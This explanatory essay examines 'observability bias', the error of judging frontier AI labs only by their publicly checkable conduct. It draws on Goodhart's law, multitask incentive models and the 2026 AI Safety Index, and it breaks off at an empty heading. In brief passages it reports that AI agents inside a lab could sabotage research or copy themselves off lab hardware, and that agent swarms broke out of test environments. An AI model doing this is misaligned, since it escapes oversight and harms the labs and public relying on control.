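# Observability bias: what happens when AI labs are judged only by conditions outsiders can check

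## What is the worry about judging AI labs by what outsiders can check?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. Some of the people who run them believe that the technology could be catastrophic, and that the outcome will be safer if people who take the danger seriously help build it. A company that justifies its work this way is a safety-motivated lab. Outsiders who find the justification plausible usually accept it only with conditions. They ask the lab to publish a frontier safety policy (a statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them), report test results with each new model, share its safety research, or publicly support regulation. These conditions are appealing largely because anyone can check whether a lab has met them.

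The worry is that conditions outsiders can check leave out a lab's hidden conduct, which includes how it uses its own models, how well it guards them and how its board decides. These conditions cover only visible conduct, which is what the lab does in public through releases, test reports, policies, papers and lobbying on the record. Observability bias is the error that comes from judging a lab by its visible conduct alone. Part of that error comes from omitting the hidden conduct. Another part may come from the lab's response, since a company that wants a good verdict has reason to work on whatever its judges look at, and its hidden conduct may come to differ more from what they see.

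### A worked list of conditions

Eli Tyre's *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab* (2026) is unusually explicit about the case for a safety-motivated lab and the conditions for endorsing one. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) Tyre largely accepts the arguments that superintelligent systems would be catastrophically misaligned, meaning that they would have goals their makers did not intend. But he does not think those arguments are strong enough evidence to bring governments to something as unprecedented as a global moratorium. He therefore wants better evidence about how AI systems behave and why, and some of it can only come from training models many times while varying one thing.

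Tyre's toy example is that almost all models answer "octopus" when asked for their favourite animal in one word. To explain this, a researcher would look through copies of a model saved at successive points in its training, find where the habit sets in, and rerun the training from that point with changes. Tyre would like to study willingness to lie and resistance to shutdown in the same way. The work needs engineers, computing infrastructure and a lot of money, and selling frontier products is one way to fund it. He is unsure that the work has to be done at the frontier. He guesses, without much confidence, that researchers could learn most of what they need from models of GPT-4's level, for tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a year and probably not billions.

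Tyre sets conditions because he thinks any such lab does harm by default, by feeding a race in AI capabilities. He describes a hypothetical company and says explicitly that he is not rating any real one. He does not sort his conditions by whether anyone could check them. A condition is checkable if an outsider can confirm, without the lab's cooperation or word, that the lab meets it. Applying that test to each of his conditions gives the following results.

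| Condition | What an outsider can look up | What the outsider cannot see | Confirmable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives say in most interviews, and nearly all testimony, that all companies may have to pause | Interviews and transcripts | Whether they mean it | Yes |
| The company issues non-binding statements on how its leaders would recognise dangerous capability levels | The statements | Whether they match internal thinking | Yes |
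| New staff hear that the company plans to pause one day and that their shares may then lose value; colleagues keep discussing when | Scattered accounts from former employees | Onboarding and daily conversation | No |
| A technically competent body with no financial stake decides when to pause | The charter, the members' names | Who decides in practice | In part |
| The company is honest and keeps commitments | Public promises set against public acts | Private promises, withheld facts | In part |
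| It deploys AI responsibly and owns up to mistakes | Failures of public products | Failures inside the company | In part |
| Its security can stop rival companies and other countries from stealing research or models | Breaches that become public | The defences, and thefts nobody has noticed | No |
| It consistently shows good judgement | How some decisions turned out | The options and information the deciders had | In part |

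Both conditions that an outsider can fully confirm concern things the company says in public.

Outsiders can check a lab's honesty only in part, and even then the evidence can arrive late. Critch (2024), in *Reformative hypocrisy and paying close enough attention*, considers a lab that keeps saying it will one day admit to a hypocritical stance. If it never does, the hypocrisy was dishonest all along, but in the meantime an observer has trouble telling whether the lab is sincere.

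The deciding body is half checkable for a different reason. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose special shares entitle it to appoint a majority of the company's board. Outsiders can confirm this from the company's legal documents, but they can't confirm whether the trustees would overrule the executives in practice, and people on internet forums disagree about it. One commenter proposed that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, should tell his staff clearly that he would not manoeuvre against the board or the trust if they tried to remove him. The commenter conceded that outsiders could not verify this unless Amodei said it in public, but still thought it worthwhile because much of his power rests on employees' loyalty, so a promise to them would constrain him. A private promise might therefore do real good inside the company even though outsiders could not use it to judge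 the lab.

In a comment on *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, the launch post of a one-person scorecard of AI companies, a reader said that Google protects its assets better than OpenAI or Anthropic do. The scorecard's creator shared that impression but said that objective criteria based on public information could hardly capture this difference in security, and asked for suggestions.

Tyre explains why he insists on conditions outsiders can see when he replies to a reader who had proposed further demands, such as devoting more than half of a lab's computing power to safety during a pause. He says that people inside the lab will know far more than he does, and that some choices that look obvious from outside will make no sense to those who have to make them. He therefore wants to withhold his endorsement if the company is not doing "some specific legible things" that he considers morally required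 of anyone who contributes to the race, but not over steps that merely seem good to him. This is reasonable as a minimum standard, because it guards against an outsider's overconfidence and gives the lab less room to excuse everything by citing context that only insiders have.

Tyre left good judgement and operational security off his original list, then added both after noticing the gaps while answering comments. This is only weak evidence of observability bias, since staff culture is just as hard to check and was on the list from the start. Still, someone looking for specific, legible requirements could plausibly overlook the protection of the models themselves.

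### What stays out of sight

Internal deployment is a lab's use of its own AI systems inside the company, often before or without public release. Harm can start there. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that AI agents working inside a lab could sabotage its research or copy themselves off its hardware, and that employees could secretly misuse a powerful model. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, contrasts this with cars and toys, where testing before sale makes sense because the main danger is to the customer. The danger was no longer only hypothetical by 2026, when the forum post *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs* discussed recent incidents in which swarms of AI agents broke out of the environments where labs were testing them.

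Security means protecting a lab's research and above all its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights has the model, so the danger begins once the weights exist, and METR notes that halting training or use does not remove it. Weak security also constrains well-meaning labs. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, if others can immediately steal a model that greatly speeds up AI research, its developer cannot give safety much priority without risking being overtaken.

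A lab's directors and the top executives who answer to them make decisions about training, using, releasing or shelving a system, and about who runs the company. These board decisions can cause harm even if nothing is released, because they determine whether the lab keeps training and using a dangerous system that nobody outside knows about.

These are close to the areas that Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want independent auditors to examine in addition to public products. The paper says most outside assessments today rely on public information and publicly accessible products. Such material rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result, so even what outsiders can see is partly selected by the company. The paper also says many of the details should stay confidential. Tyre likewise allows his ideal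 lab to keep trade secrets and withhold information that would be dangerous to publish. Even an honest lab would therefore have gaps in its public record, so a gap is not evidence of bad faith.

### The argument in steps

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the worry runs as follows.

1. People who judge a lab from outside use only its visible conduct.
2. The people who run the lab care about that judgement.
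3. They therefore put effort into visible conduct.
4. Hidden conduct suffers, or diverges from the public picture.
5. So a pass says less about the lab than it seems to.

Several authors have published parts of this argument about AI labs, but none appears to have set out the whole. The closest is *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs*, which treats the public world as the labs' testing environment and warns that weak scrutiny will let them "hack the public safety benchmark". In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) makes a similar point about safety problems rather than companies, arguing that leaders are unlikely to deploy a system while a problem they can understand remains open, but that this does not protect against problems they cannot understand.

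The argument describes two different errors. One is a measurement error, which follows from premise 1 alone. The judge leaves out hidden conduct, so the verdict is incomplete even if nobody at the lab knows about the judge. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) retells a medical case with this kind of error, in which no patient was trying to fool anyone. Researchers asked which entries in a patient's record best predicted a later stroke, and found accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies among them. The data contained diagnoses that doctors had made and billed, not strokes themselves, so the model had largely picked out people who go to the doctor a lot.

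The incentive part also needs premises 2 to 4, because it arises only if the people being judged respond. Thomas and Uminsky also describe this, using the example of the American bank Wells Fargo, which treated cross-selling, the sale of further products to existing customers, as a sign of lasting customer relationships. Managers pressed employees to raise the cross-selling figure, and employees opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent, so the figure rose while customer relationships got worse.

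Each premise can fail. Some judges know more than what is on the public record. For example, the commenter who proposed the promise by Amodei rated Anthropic the best governed of the companies trying to build AGI, and he based that view partly on personal connections and private knowledge. To that extent, premise 1 does not apply to him, though it still applies to anyone who has to rely on the published reasons.

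As for premise 2, labs have benefited from good opinion. After a group of researchers left OpenAI in 2021 and founded Anthropic, prominent people in the AI safety community advised engineers to apply there, and wealthy allies invested. But not every judge has that much influence. The creator of AI Lab Watch had hoped for public attention and admitted at launch that the project was not on track to get it. If nobody at a lab reads a checklist, it cannot change what the lab does, though it can still mislead the people who use it.

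*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) gives some support to premise 3. It describes entire development pipelines built around standardised tests and safety audits that are increasingly public and that rival developers watch closely. But the paper is mostly about testing models, and a company might chase test scores without treating its published policies or its board the same way.

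The argument depends most on premise 4, which has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, the public picture improves while hidden conduct stays the same, which is enough for the conclusion. Suppose that at first only careful companies publish a safety policy, and that these companies also secure their model weights. An outsider who sees a policy can then guess that the company's security is good. Once endorsements depend on having a policy, careless companies publish one too, and the outsider can no longer rely on that guess, even though no company's security has got worse. In the stronger version, security does get worse, because attention and staff have moved to the policy. That is a claim about how organisations divide their effort, and it needs a separate theory to support it.

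### Goodhart's law

The general form of the incentive problem is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, an adviser to the Bank of England. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation and looked for a target they could influence more directly. Each tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account posted on a central-banking blog, Goodhart concedes that the oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 would have weakened them somewhat anyway. But he was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the very measures the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he stated the law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it for purposes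 of control.

McIntyre (2000) cites an encyclopaedia's explanation of one mechanism, which is that financial institutions can easily devise new types of assets, so a limit on one kind of money sends business into another. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, clarifies that the law concerns genuine correlations that depend on the institutions in force when the data was collected, not correlations that were accidental from the start. For AI labs, this means that even if published policies once went together with careful companies, that would not show that they still do after outsiders begin to demand such policies.

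The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her setting is closer to AI labs than Goodhart's was. She observed that the audits examined a university's provision for educating students more than the education itself.

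Goodhart also writes in *Goodhart's law* that authorities who set a target often want to show that it has been met. To claim success, they may go easy on those who manipulate the result. The short version of the law leaves this out. Someone who has publicly endorsed a lab for meeting a list of conditions could be tempted to go easy on the lab for the same reason.

Goodhart's law gives good reason to suspect that a condition will lose value once labs aim at it, but it does not establish that a lab that polishes its public reports will protect its model weights less well. Goodhart meant his remark as a humorous throwaway line and says it rested on limited empirical observation, without deeper analysis.

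## Why would testing visible conduct change hidden conduct?

Goodhart's law concerns measures, whereas the stronger version of premise 4 holds that managers and staff take effort away from hidden work when outsiders reward visible work. Economists have a standard model of this shift. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an agent who works for a principal, as an employee does for an employer, and whose effort the principal cannot see directly.

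In earlier models of this kind, the agent usually had a single task. The main reason not to reward results heavily was that results depend partly on luck, so strong rewards expose a cautious agent to risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the agent several tasks, only some of which the principal could measure. A reward then also affects how the agent divides his attention among the tasks.

### How a reward for one task can hurt another

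Holmstrom and Milgrom open with a dispute over paying American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, writing and speech in favour of the basic skills on the exam. The opponents preferred a fixed wage, and Holmstrom and Milgrom found conditions under which they are right.

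In the main version of their model, the burden of work on the agent depends only on the total attention he gives to all his tasks, and each further hour is harder to spare than the last. Spending more time on the exam therefore makes it harder to spare time for anything else. The agent also does some work for no reward, because he enjoys it up to a point. This unpaid effort can be left out of a model with a single task, since it does not change the best contract. It matters a great deal when there are several tasks, because a reward for one task can displace unpaid effort on another.

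Suppose a homeowner hires a builder for a renovation and can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Suppose also that the job is worth nothing to the owner without those unmeasured qualities. If the owner pays a bonus for punctuality, the builder gains by spending time on speed but not on care, so he puts all his attention into speed and the job is worthless. If the owner pays only a fixed price, the builder still works as much as he likes to work anyway, and because he doesn't mind how he divides his time, he follows the owner's wishes. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that in this case, among contracts that pay a fixed sum plus a bonus proportional to measured performance, the best bonus is zero, even if the builder does not mind risk.

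In less extreme cases some reward can be worthwhile. For a teacher with one measurable and one unmeasurable task, the best reward is positive or negative according to the sign of

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are what the principal gains from a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much extra work on one task raises the cost of further work on the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the cost of further unmeasured work rises as the teacher does more of it. The ratio C₁₂ / C₂₂ is the unmeasured effort lost for each unit of measured effort gained. If an extra hour of exam practice displaces half an hour of other teaching, and that other teaching is three times as valuable, the result is 1 − (3 × 0.5) = −0.5. Because this is negative, the principal should not reward exam results at all.

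Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of the electronics industry as support. In those studies, the best predictor that a firm would employ its own salespeople rather than use independent agents was how hard it was to measure each person's sales. This fits the model, but it is evidence about the arrangements firms choose and doesn't show what happens to neglected work.

Outsiders who judge a frontier lab are roughly in the principal's position, and the reward they offer is endorsement, along with the recruits or political goodwill that may follow. But the equivalent of a fixed wage would be trusting the lab whatever it shows, which works only if the lab cares about its hidden conduct anyway. Outsiders set conditions partly because they do not know what sort of lab they are dealing with, whereas the principal in the model knows what sort of agent he has hired.

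### A worked example

This illustration uses an invented lab and invented numbers. The lab splits 10 units of safety effort into v units of visible work and h units of hidden work. Each kind of work has diminishing returns. Visible work adds 2√v to safety and hidden work adds 2√h, so true safety is 2√v + 2√h.

The lab cares about true safety, but it also gets an extra reward r for whatever outsiders can see. It therefore maximises

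(1 + r) × 2√v + 2√h

At the lab's best split, shifting a little effort either way gains it nothing, so (1 + r)/√v = 1/√h, which rearranges to v/h = (1 + r)². Without extra reward (r = 0), the lab splits its effort equally, 5 and 5, and true safety is 8.94. At r = 1, it puts 8 into visible conduct and 2 into hidden conduct, and true safety falls to 8.49. At r = 2, the split is 9 and 1, and true safety falls to 8.00. As r rises from 0 to 2, the visible score, 2√v, rises from 4.47 to 6.00.

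Nobody at this lab cheats, and its visible work improves safety. Total safety still falls by about a tenth because the lab does too much visible work and too little hidden work. The loss would be larger if hidden failures could undo visible successes, as when someone steals a well-tested model and strips out its safeguards. If safety depended only on whichever kind of work the lab did less of, it would fall from the level that 5 units of work support to the level that 1 unit supports.

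The example is also biased against outside tests, because the lab starts with the best split and any shift makes things worse. A real company might do too little visible work to begin with, since unflattering test results can embarrass it and published research can help its rivals. If the lab valued visible work at half its true worth, it would start with 2 units visible and 8 hidden, and a reward of r = 0.5 would move it to the best split.

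The loss of safety also depends on whether outsiders set a pass mark or reward every increase in visible effort. Suppose they endorse the lab once visible effort reaches 6 units and give no credit for more. The lab then moves one unit from hidden to visible effort, leaving 4 hidden, and true safety falls only from 8.94 to 8.90. Tyre's conditions for endorsing a lab are closer to this kind of pass mark, while a published ranking is closer to an open-ended reward, because each lab gains by scoring above the next.

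### What happens when the lab can hire more people

So far, total effort has been fixed, so any increase in visible effort has reduced hidden effort by the same amount. Suppose instead that the lab can buy as much effort as it likes at a constant cost c per unit. It expands each kind of work until the last unit is worth what it costs, which gives v = (1 + r)²/c² and h = 1/c². With c² = 0.2 (c ≈ 0.45) and no reward, the lab again chooses 5 units of each.

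At r = 1, visible effort rises from 5 to 20 and true safety rises to 13.42. Hidden effort stays at 5 because the reward r does not appear in the formula for h. The lab spends more on visible work than that work would be worth to it without the reward, but outsiders who care only about safety are better off.

Most real organisations probably fall between a fixed budget and unlimited hiring at a constant price. Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that each further unit of total effort costs more than the last fits these cases. If the marginal cost rises in proportion to total effort, and the lab again starts with 5 units each of visible and hidden effort, a reward of r = 1 raises visible effort to about 10.9 and cuts hidden effort to about 2.7. True safety rises to 9.89, even though the lab does little more than half as much hidden work as before.

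| How the lab gets its effort | Reward r | Visible effort | Hidden effort | Visible score | True safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | 0 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 8.94 |
| Fixed total of 10 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 5.66 | 8.49 |
| Fixed total of 10 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 6.00 | 8.00 |
| Rising cost | 1 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 6.59 | 9.89 |
| Constant cost | 1 | 20 | 5 | 8.94 | 13.42 |

A visible test therefore makes hidden conduct worse only if the two kinds of work compete for something scarce. A company that can raise billions is less likely to run short of money than of executives' attention, computing power, or the few people who know a model well enough to test or secure it. An outside contractor can format a system card (the report a lab publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards) without taking anything away from hidden work. But hidden work probably suffers if the engineers who would have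 built internal monitoring spend a month on the tests for the card.

The same condition appears in work on AI systems with incomplete goals. According to *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell formalised the idea that when a system makes the best possible use of its resources, leaving some human preferences out of its goal can be catastrophic. With no resources to spare, the system can pursue its goal further only by taking resources from whatever the goal leaves out.

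Visible work can also help hidden work. Suppose a lab builds monitoring tools for a public release, to catch customers who misuse the model, and then uses them on its own staff and the AI agents it runs internally. Rewarding the visible work then improves hidden conduct too, even on a fixed budget if the tools save enough effort. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, C₁₂ is negative in this case, and the best reward for the measured task is stronger as a result. So demanding safeguards that a lab can reuse internally is less risky than demanding documents that are useful only to outside readers.

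Holmstrom and Milgrom also advise dividing the work between two people, giving one the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong rewards, and the other the tasks that are hardest to measure. The person with the strong rewards then has no unmeasured duties to neglect. A lab could do something similar by giving its security team a protected budget and judging it separately from the people who publish. This only partly solves the problem, because the executives who divide money and computing power between the two teams are still responsible for both tasks, and they care most about outside opinion.

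### Which Goodhart effects apply to labs

In the worked example, the visible score stops tracking safety because effort shifts toward what outsiders can check. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four kinds of ways a measure and a goal can diverge. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal, can observe only a proxy for it, and accepts whatever scores above some threshold. An outsider who endorses any lab that satisfies a checklist is in much the same position.

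A regressional effect can occur without any reaction from the lab. If a score is true quality plus noise, the highest scorers tend to have both high quality and lucky noise, so their scores tend to overstate their quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Its remedy is Bayesian reasoning, which here means discounting a high score in proportion to how noisy it is. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that every imperfect measure produces the effect. For AI labs, this effect belongs to the measurement part of observability bias.

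Extremal effects also occur without anyone trying to fool the regulator. A relationship between measure and goal that held at lower scores can fail at very high ones. Even if labs that published ten pages of test results were usually more careful than labs that published two, a lab that published three hundred would not necessarily be more careful still.

A causal effect comes from the regulator's own intervention. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking, which raises their scores on two different tests but probably weakens the correlation between those scores. Changing the grades directly would be cruder and would not affect what the pupils had learned. An outsider who gives every lab a template for a frontier safety policy might have a similar effect, because having a policy would no longer distinguish the careful labs.

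Adversarial effects require a second party with its own aims, and they are the effects to expect from a lab that knows outsiders are judging it. Even without an explicit reward, an agent can study the regulator's measure in advance and arrange for its own aims to score well on it, so that the regulator ends up selecting for those aims. When the regulator does offer a reward, Manheim and Garrabrant call the result a "cobra effect", after a story from colonial India in which the British authorities supposedly paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Formally, the reward adds the regulator's measure to the agent's existing goal. The worked example has the same form, since the lab's own goal is true safety and outsiders add r × 2√v to it.

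A lab that responds to a reward can also cause the other kinds of Goodhart effect. It can push a measure into a range where it no longer means much, or publish a policy with nothing behind it. But Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between measure and goal, which can happen while the goal itself doesn't change. An empty policy breaks that relationship without changing hidden conduct, as in the weaker version of premise 4. Hidden conduct gets worse only if the lab moves effort away from it. Thomas and Uminsky, who draw on a study of targets in English health care, list this among the forms of gaming as "output distortions".

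### Adopting a policy without changing the work

Sociologists have a different explanation of why an organisation's daily work comes to differ from its public face. Researchers kept finding that staff broke the rules and did not carry out decisions, so Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why modern organisations have such elaborate formal structures. They argued that organisations adopt many departments, policies and programmes because courts, professions, governments and the public regard them as proper. These bring an organisation legitimacy and resources whether or not they improve the work.

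These structures often fit the work badly, because general rules suit particular cases poorly and different outside groups make incompatible demands. An organisation would lose support if it refused the structures, and legitimacy if it admitted that they did not match its work. Close inspection would only document the mismatch. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations respond by decoupling: they keep the formal structure, let staff do the work as circumstances require, and avoid examining the gap. Their examples include hospitals that try to ignore information on cure rates and schools that play down measures of achievement.

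Outsiders help hide the gap between visible and hidden conduct. Meyer and Rowan observe that accrediting bodies, boards of trustees and government agencies often accept credentials and vague goals at face value, because doing so gives them more stability and certainty than inspection would. Goodhart's warning about lenient authorities is similar, because they too have a reason not to look.

Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling where outsiders find it hard to appraise an organisation's output, and they give research and development units as an example. An AI lab's safety work fits that description better than its commercial products do, because customers soon notice whether a product works. A frontier safety policy is a formal structure in Meyer and Rowan's sense, so they would expect it to be only loosely connected to what engineers do each day.

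A lab with a loose connection between policy and practice may still behave well. Meyer and Rowan argue that the confidence people show in such organisations is "in no way fraudulent". Staff who believe in the institution commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes, often by informal means that break the official rules. A decoupled lab could therefore behave better than its policy requires, in ways that no document records.

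Decoupling can happen even when effort is not scarce, because a lab can adopt a policy with almost no work and carry on exactly as before. The theory therefore supports the weaker version of premise 4 even where the multitask model predicts no harm. It gives less support to the stronger version, though it suggests one way hidden conduct could get worse. Meyer and Rowan propose that decoupled organisations try to minimise inspection by their own managers as well as by outsiders. If executives stopped asking how internal deployment was going because the answers might contradict the published policy, faults would last longer even if no staff had been moved to other work.

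In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. They found that companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where outsiders knew much less than the company did, the gap was deliberate and depended on what managers thought was in their interest. Where outside groups wanted conflicting things, the gap tended to emerge unplanned and depended on how far managers agreed about what was happening around them. AI labs probably face both conditions, so a gap between a lab's policy and its practice would not by itself show that anyone had set out to deceive.

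Organisations can also come to follow policies they adopted for appearances. In their review of existing research, *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argue that growing demands for accountability and transparency put organisations under more pressure to bring their practices into line with their policies. The review doesn't count how many organisations changed. At a lab, the company might appoint someone to run the policy, that person would need a budget and a schedule of tests, and employees worried about a model could quote the policy to their managers. A condition that at first rewarded only a written policy would then have improved hidden conduct.

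Bromley and Powell also note that an organisation can carry out its policy faithfully and still fail to achieve what the policy was for. A lab might run every test it had promised without any of them detecting the danger that mattered. An outsider who confirmed that the lab followed its policy would then overestimate how safe it was, even though the lab had not moved effort away from hidden work or faked anything.

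### When a higher standard still helps

If a score is an imperfect guide to a lab's conduct, outsiders need to know whether raising the pass mark still picks out better labs. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) answer this mathematically in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the two. For a lab, G would be its real conduct, M its public score, and ξ the amount by which the score overstates that conduct. They then consider only cases where M exceeds a threshold, and raise that threshold as far as it will go.

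| Outcome | What happens as the bar rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | M remains informative about G, and the average G climbs to its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation between M and G fades to zero, but the average G still climbs to its maximum |
| Weak | The average G stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The average G falls to its minimum |

The benign outcome occurs when G and ξ both follow bell curves and G varies more than ξ. With a for the variance of G, b for the variance of ξ and c for their covariance, the average G above a high bar m is approximately

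m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Suppose that real conduct has a variance of 4, the discrepancy between score and conduct has a variance of 1, and the two are unrelated. Real conduct then accounts for 4/5 of the variance in scores, so each extra point on the pass mark brings 0.8 points of real conduct. As the pass mark rises, however, differences in score among the labs that pass become less informative about differences in conduct. Outsiders could reasonably raise the pass mark, but they should put little weight on how the passing labs rank.

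Majka and El-Mhamdi's result assumes that G varies more than ξ, and this condition matters. Suppose instead that real conduct has a variance of 1, the discrepancy has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5 because the labs with the worst hidden conduct do the most to look good. The same fraction is now −0.5/2, or −0.25, so a higher score predicts slightly worse conduct.

The problem can be worse when the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous values are rare but not negligible. In an earlier paper, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that if extreme discrepancies are more common than extreme values of the goal G, then among the top scores, higher scores go with lower values of G. Majka and El-Mhamdi worked out an example in which large discrepancies also tend to accompany small values of G. An extremely high score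 then almost always reflects a huge discrepancy, and the average G shrinks towards zero as the bar rises. For one setting of their formula, doubling the bar cuts the average G to a quarter.

For labs, the size of the possible discrepancy depends partly on what outsiders give credit for. If the condition is that a company lets outsiders rerun a fixed set of tests on its public model, the company can gain only so much by presentation. There is no such limit when credit depends on the number of papers, pledges or pages, all of which a rich company can produce without being careful. It is therefore safer to tighten conditions that limit what a company can gain by presentation.

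These results assume a fixed population whose members don't change their behavior in response to the test, and Majka and El-Mhamdi say they have not yet considered adversarial players. This limitation matters a great deal for AI companies, which can respond to a test. In the worked example with a fixed budget of effort, a pass mark of 8 units of visible effort would push hidden effort down from 5 to 2, so the population would get worse as outsiders selected from it. There are also too few frontier labs to estimate how often extreme discrepancies occur. In practice, a judge has to ask how easily a lab could meet a condition if its hidden conduct were poor, and whose time it would spend doing so.

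## What do current ratings of AI labs measure?

Scorecards, which rate several labs on a common list of indicators, are the most systematic judgements of labs that outsiders publish. Their makers usually explain what they counted, so a reader can work out how much the scores depend on visible conduct. One of the most detailed is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains.

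### How a company gets its grade

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. Most of it was material companies had published, such as system cards, research papers and policies. They added press reports and results from public safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests for AI models. In April they sent the companies a survey of about 35 questions on matters companies rarely disclose. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered it, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

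Seven outside experts then graded the evidence, each taking the domains closest to their field. They gave every company one letter per domain and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The grading sheets define each letter grade. In risk assessment, for example, an A requires state-of-the-art tests with independent review, and an F means there is no credible assessment. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains, with an A worth 4 points and an F worth none. It keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which indicators raised or lowered a company's score.

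Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and got a C, as did Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Reviewers judged even the leading companies harshly, partly because those companies had weakened earlier pledges to pause.

The three leading companies all got their best grades in information sharing (B+, B- and B-) and their worst in existential safety (D+, D+ and D), which concerns their preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. We would expect this pattern if labs worked mainly on what outsiders can see. But publishing a model's instructions is much easier than working out how to control a system more capable than its makers, so the pattern is only weak evidence that labs neglect hidden work.

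The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It says it also has difficulty telling whether a company that discloses little is doing little, because companies control what they disclose. It explains that it designed the indicators around these constraints and concentrated on areas where it could identify meaningful differences between companies. This probably makes the grades more reliable for the matters they cover, but the institute chose those matters partly because they were visible. It concedes that the Index may undervalue safety culture as a result.

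### What the 37 indicators rest on

The table below classifies the institute's indicators by the main evidence that each one's definition or summary points to. The institute itself doesn't classify them by kind of evidence. The percentages in the last column assume that all indicators within a domain count equally. They are only a rough guide, because reviewers were free to weight the indicators differently.

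| Main evidence | Examples | Indicators | Share of overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, statements and signatures from the company | Tests for dangerous capabilities, frontier safety policies, safety research, signing the EU's code of practice | 26 | 72% |
| Published reports by journalists, courts and other outsiders | Major incidents, military use, treatment of whistleblowers | 3 | 8% |
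| Outside tests of a public model | Four sets of safety benchmarks | 4 | 7% |
| The company's own answers to the institute | Outside testing before release, monitoring of internal use, quality of the whistleblowing policy, taking part in the survey | 4 | 13% |
| Independently confirmed internal practice | None | 0 | 0% |

About seven in ten indicators depend mainly on what the company has published, said or signed. A few placements are debatable. Information about outside testing before release comes from system cards as well as the survey, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published their whistleblowing policies. Moving those two indicators to the first row would raise its count to 28, but the last row would still be empty.

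One indicator aimed at that last row is whether a company has hired independent experts to check the accuracy and quality of its own tests for dangerous capabilities. The grading sheet has the entry "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies. The institute looked for this kind of evidence, so the gap comes at least partly from the companies.

The documents in the first row also differ in how much they prove. DeepSeek and Mistral have signed general safety commitments but published no frontier safety policy, and both got an F for their safety frameworks, so the reviewers evidently gave little credit for signing. A system card can be better evidence because it may include work by outsiders. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, examined versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 before release. But Anthropic wrote its own summary of the key findings, and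 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both say that they make the final decision about what their reports include about outside tests.

The four benchmark indicators depend least on a company's word, and their results do not always match the overall grades. Alibaba Cloud's model had the highest average, 0.98 out of 1, on HELM Safety, a Stanford collection of five tests of harmful or biased behaviour. Z.ai's model came first on AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests that break regulations or company policies. Yet both companies got a D- overall, and neither has published a frontier safety policy. These results show that the overall ranking depends much more on documents than on tests. They do not show that the ranking is wrong, because both companies' models did worse than Anthropic's and OpenAI's on another of the benchmark collections, and a public model's good behaviour is weak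 evidence of what happens inside the company. None of the four indicators had results for Meta's flagship model, Muse Spark.

### Internal deployment, security and board decisions

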